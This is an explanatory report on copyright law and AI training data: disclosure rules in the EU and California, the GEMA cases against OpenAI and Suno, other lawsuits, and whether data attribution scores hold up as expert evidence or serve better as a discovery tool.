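Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, the European Commission has explained that the summary should help rights holders obtain information and enforce their rights. When GEMA sued the music generator Suno, Suno argued that a provider that publishes the summary has no further copyright obligations. The court rejected this argument because the Act creates no new exception to copyright.

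California has a similar law, AB 2013, which since 1 January 2026 has required developers to post a high-level summary of their training data, including whether the data contain copyrighted material. The Senate committee observed that an owner who wants to know about a particular work still has to file a lawsuit, which many artists can't afford.

A second California bill, AB 412, would have let copyright owners ask developers whether their works were in the training data. Under its last version, published in the California Legislature's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2026), an owner would have sent the developer proof of identity and the work's copyright registration number. The developer would then have had 30 days to search its training data and list the owner's works that it found. The search would have had to cover exact and substantially similar copies, even if they had been cropped,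 resized or converted to another file format. Each day of delay past the deadline would have been a separate violation costing the developer at least $1,000, but the developer would have had another 30 days to correct the violation before the owner could sue.

The bill did not become law. A Senate committee held it on 13 August 2026 (LegiScan, *CA AB412*), and the legislative session ended on 31 August (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026).

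The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, had called compliance with the version of 28 May impossible because developers would have to keep a list of every copyrighted work they had trained on (EFF, 2026). Its letter pointed out that nobody can search the Copyright Office's records automatically on a large scale, that one registration may cover a whole group of photographs, and that an owner may register a work after the developer has searched. This objection is strong against a standing list but much weaker against the final version, in which the owner starts the process and supplies the number.

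The bill still did not let developers demand a copy of the work in a form suitable for training, so a developer might have had a registration number for an obscure drawing but no good image to search with. This problem seems solvable, since the bill let developers request other information they reasonably needed, which might have included a low-resolution image. A coalition of opponents also called the 11 June version infeasible and objected to the penalties.

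None of these three measures requires a developer to identify the works that influenced an output. AB 412 came closest to an attribution method, since a search for similar copies resembles retrieval. But the search compared the owner's work with the training files, not with the model's outputs. Similarity suits that purpose, because a close match in the files is direct evidence that the developer had the work.

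### Proving that an output copies a work

Similarity between a work and an output does not by itself prove infringement. Under American law, two people can each hold copyright in nearly identical works if they created them independently. According to the Senate committee's analysis, a claimant therefore needs either direct evidence of copying, or both evidence that the other side had access to the work and substantial evidence of copying. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) adds that the similarity must concern protected expression, and that the developer must have no defence such as fair use. For example, a song may strongly influence the rhythm of a generated clip even though the clip contains nothing from the song that copyright protects.

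The clearest example of how a court deals with this is *GEMA v OpenAI*, which the Munich Regional Court decided on 11 November 2025 (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025). GEMA sued over the lyrics of nine German songs. Its lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the words of a named song were, with web search switched off so that it couldn't fetch the lyrics online. The answers were altered but clearly recognisable versions of the originals.

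The court reasoned in three steps:

1. Nobody disputed that OpenAI had used the lyrics in training.
2. The answers matched the lyrics, and the questions were too simple to have supplied the words.
3. The lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence.

It concluded that the model had memorised the lyrics, and that both the model and its answers infringed copyright.

OpenAI argued that users can provoke such outputs. To show this, it gave the chatbot 13 small riddles, one of which asked for the product of six and six, and the answers together formed lines from two of the songs. The court thought this demonstration helped GEMA, because it showed how much a user has to steer the chatbot when the words come from the prompt.

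The judges did not need to know which training file had produced which line. They left open exactly how memorisation works and held that nobody has to locate a separate record of the lyrics inside the model. They mentioned another method for cases where the training data are unknown, which is to examine how much probability the model assigns to each word. The summary *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

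The evidence against Suno is more open to dispute. LG München I (2026) records that GEMA entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and four times for "Mambo No. 5", and that Suno produces two recordings per prompt. If each recording had a 1% chance of closely resembling the original by accident, the chance of at least one such match would be 97% for the first song (352 recordings) but only 8% for the second (eight recordings). The court excluded chance because the matches were long and complex. That reasoning is sound if an accidental match of that length is far less likely than 1%. A claimant could strengthen such evidence by reporting how many recordings matched, as well as presenting the best one.

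Courts also disagree about what counts as a copy. Hollich reports in *AI, Copyright, and the Commons* that a British court held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that the image generator Stable Diffusion does not itself infringe, because the model keeps no copies of the pictures it trained on. A more accurate attribution score could not settle whether a model's parameters can legally count as a copy.

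### Grimmelmann's objection

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, thinks working attribution would be valuable because it would reveal whether a similarity came from copying or coincidence. But MIT reports that, to him, the attribution decay Dai and Gifford found suggests that "attribution will fail for interesting models". If so, courts and technologists would need other ways to assess copying.

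The lyrics case supports this view. The court noted that models seem to memorise a text mainly when it occurs many times in the training data, and popular lyrics appear on many websites. Removing any one of those pages would probably have changed the chatbot's answer very little, so each page could have a leave-one-out effect near zero even though the answer was plainly a copy. To rule out coincidence, the judges cited an article on memorisation that Grimmelmann wrote with A. Feder Cooper, rather than leave-one-out effects.

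Gifford draws a different legal conclusion from attribution decay. Gifford argues that if an output doesn't depend on any individual training item, that bears on whether it is a derivative work, and that developers should adopt methods that let them show their outputs aren't derivative. But such methods can let through copies of widely reproduced works, such as these lyrics, so a court shouldn't accept a developer's assurance without comparing the output with known works.

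*Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) defends a counterfactual test, under which an output depends on a work if a model trained without that work could not produce the output. If comparable outputs consistently fail to appear without the claimant's work, that is evidence that the work was necessary. The paper offers the test as a complement to existing copyright law.

This test is more informative when the output disappears than when it remains. If it disappears, a judge has useful evidence that the work contributed to it, provided the experiment removed nothing else of importance. If it remains, near-copies of the work may have supplied it. Even when the output disappears, that doesn't prove infringement. A generator might lose a rare painting technique when one artist's pictures are missing from its training data, but copyright protects the pictures, not the technique.

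### Measuring harm and gain

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, 13 authors sued over books used to train Meta's language model. Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta. The authors had presented no meaningful evidence that AI-generated books were damaging the market for theirs, but he suggested that authors with better evidence of this could often win. An influence score would not have supplied that evidence, since a novelist can lose sales to generated novels whether or not her own book changed the model.

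In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, by contrast, the court rejected the fair use defense, also without needing attribution scores. Ross had used material derived from Thomson Reuters' legal database to build a competing research tool. The court relied on that purpose and on the effect on the market. The case is on appeal.

Parties can also settle large claims without measuring how much each work influenced a model. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over the pirated books, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives 20 July 2026 as the date of final approval. The Senate committee had reported that each author in the affected group was expected to receive around $3,000.

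Attribution scores would be more relevant if a court had to decide what share of a developer's revenue came from particular works. The Munich court ordered OpenAI to disclose its revenue from the infringing acts and held it liable for damages, without setting an amount. But the music tests by Zhang and colleagues suggest that current scores are too inaccurate to divide revenue this way.

### How attribution fares as expert evidence

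In American federal courts, the judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert's technical evidence. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) lists four criteria that the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision gives judges: testing, peer review, a known error rate and general acceptance in the field. Judges also ask whether standards control how an expert applies the technique. *Causality and Association* (2007) explains that these criteria are flexible, and that a later decision requires above all that experts be as rigorous in court as they would be outside it.

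Attribution does best on testability, because retraining a model without a catalogue can disprove a claim about what would happen if the catalogue were left out. But researchers have mostly run these tests on small models or short training runs, and a good result there doesn't validate the method for the large commercial systems in the lawsuits.

Peer review also gives some reason to trust the published methods. Dai and Gifford's study, for example, appeared in *Nature Communications*. But a review of a method doesn't cover a company's private version of it, which may use different settings and shortcuts.

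Nobody knows how often attribution methods are wrong about disputed outputs of large generators. Researchers usually report correlations, which don't measure how often a method flags the wrong song. If a tool wrongly flagged one song in a thousand, and the generator was trained on a million songs, the tool would wrongly flag about 1,000 songs for every generated clip. Even if the clip depended on one song and the tool always caught it, a flagged song would have only about a 0.1% chance of being the right one, so an expert who told a jury that the tool was "99.9% accurate" would badly mislead it.

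Standards are weaker still, because no agreed rule settles how an expert should choose the behaviour, the change to the data and the training process. Li and colleagues found that two reasonable choices can produce almost unrelated rankings, so opposing experts could give contradictory answers even if both calculated correctly. A court could reduce this problem by fixing these choices before either expert computes a score.

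Deng and colleagues list copyright compliance among the applications of data attribution, which shows interest in that use but not agreement that it works. Hollich, who works at Creative Commons, writes that individual works generally cannot be traced reliably to specific AI responses. Researchers do accept influence functions for jobs such as finding mislabelled data, but that doesn't mean they accept them for other uses.

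On this evidence, a judge would have good reason to exclude a score offered as proof that one song caused a particular output of a large generator. But for a small model or a generator adapted to a few catalogues, an expert could retrain several times without the claimant's catalogue, measure the effect instead of estimating it, and report the variation between runs.

### Scores as a guide to the search

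Scores have a more promising role before trial. Lawyers already use software to search millions of electronic documents for relevant ones, a process called eDiscovery. According to *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), the federal rule on expert testimony is unlikely to directly govern claims about such searches, but how well they work is still a scientific question. The paper quotes a judge's view that a court needs reliable information to decide whether a search method was appropriate.

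An attribution score could serve the same purpose. An expert with access to the generator and its training data could use influence and similarity scores to pick 1,000 songs out of a million. Musicians could then compare those songs with the disputed clip, and the expert could look for further copies of any match. A thousand false alarms would make the tool useless as proof, but here they would only give the musicians more songs to listen to. At trial, the evidence would be the matching song and the record of its use, so the jury would not need to trust the score.

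In a search, missing a song is the greater danger, because a score near zero might end the enquiry too early. The expert should therefore check the claimant's own works whatever their scores, as well as a random sample of low-ranked songs, and report how many matches the sample contains. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* points out that neither claimants nor courts normally have access to the model, the training details or the data. Claimants would therefore usually need a court order before such a search could take place.
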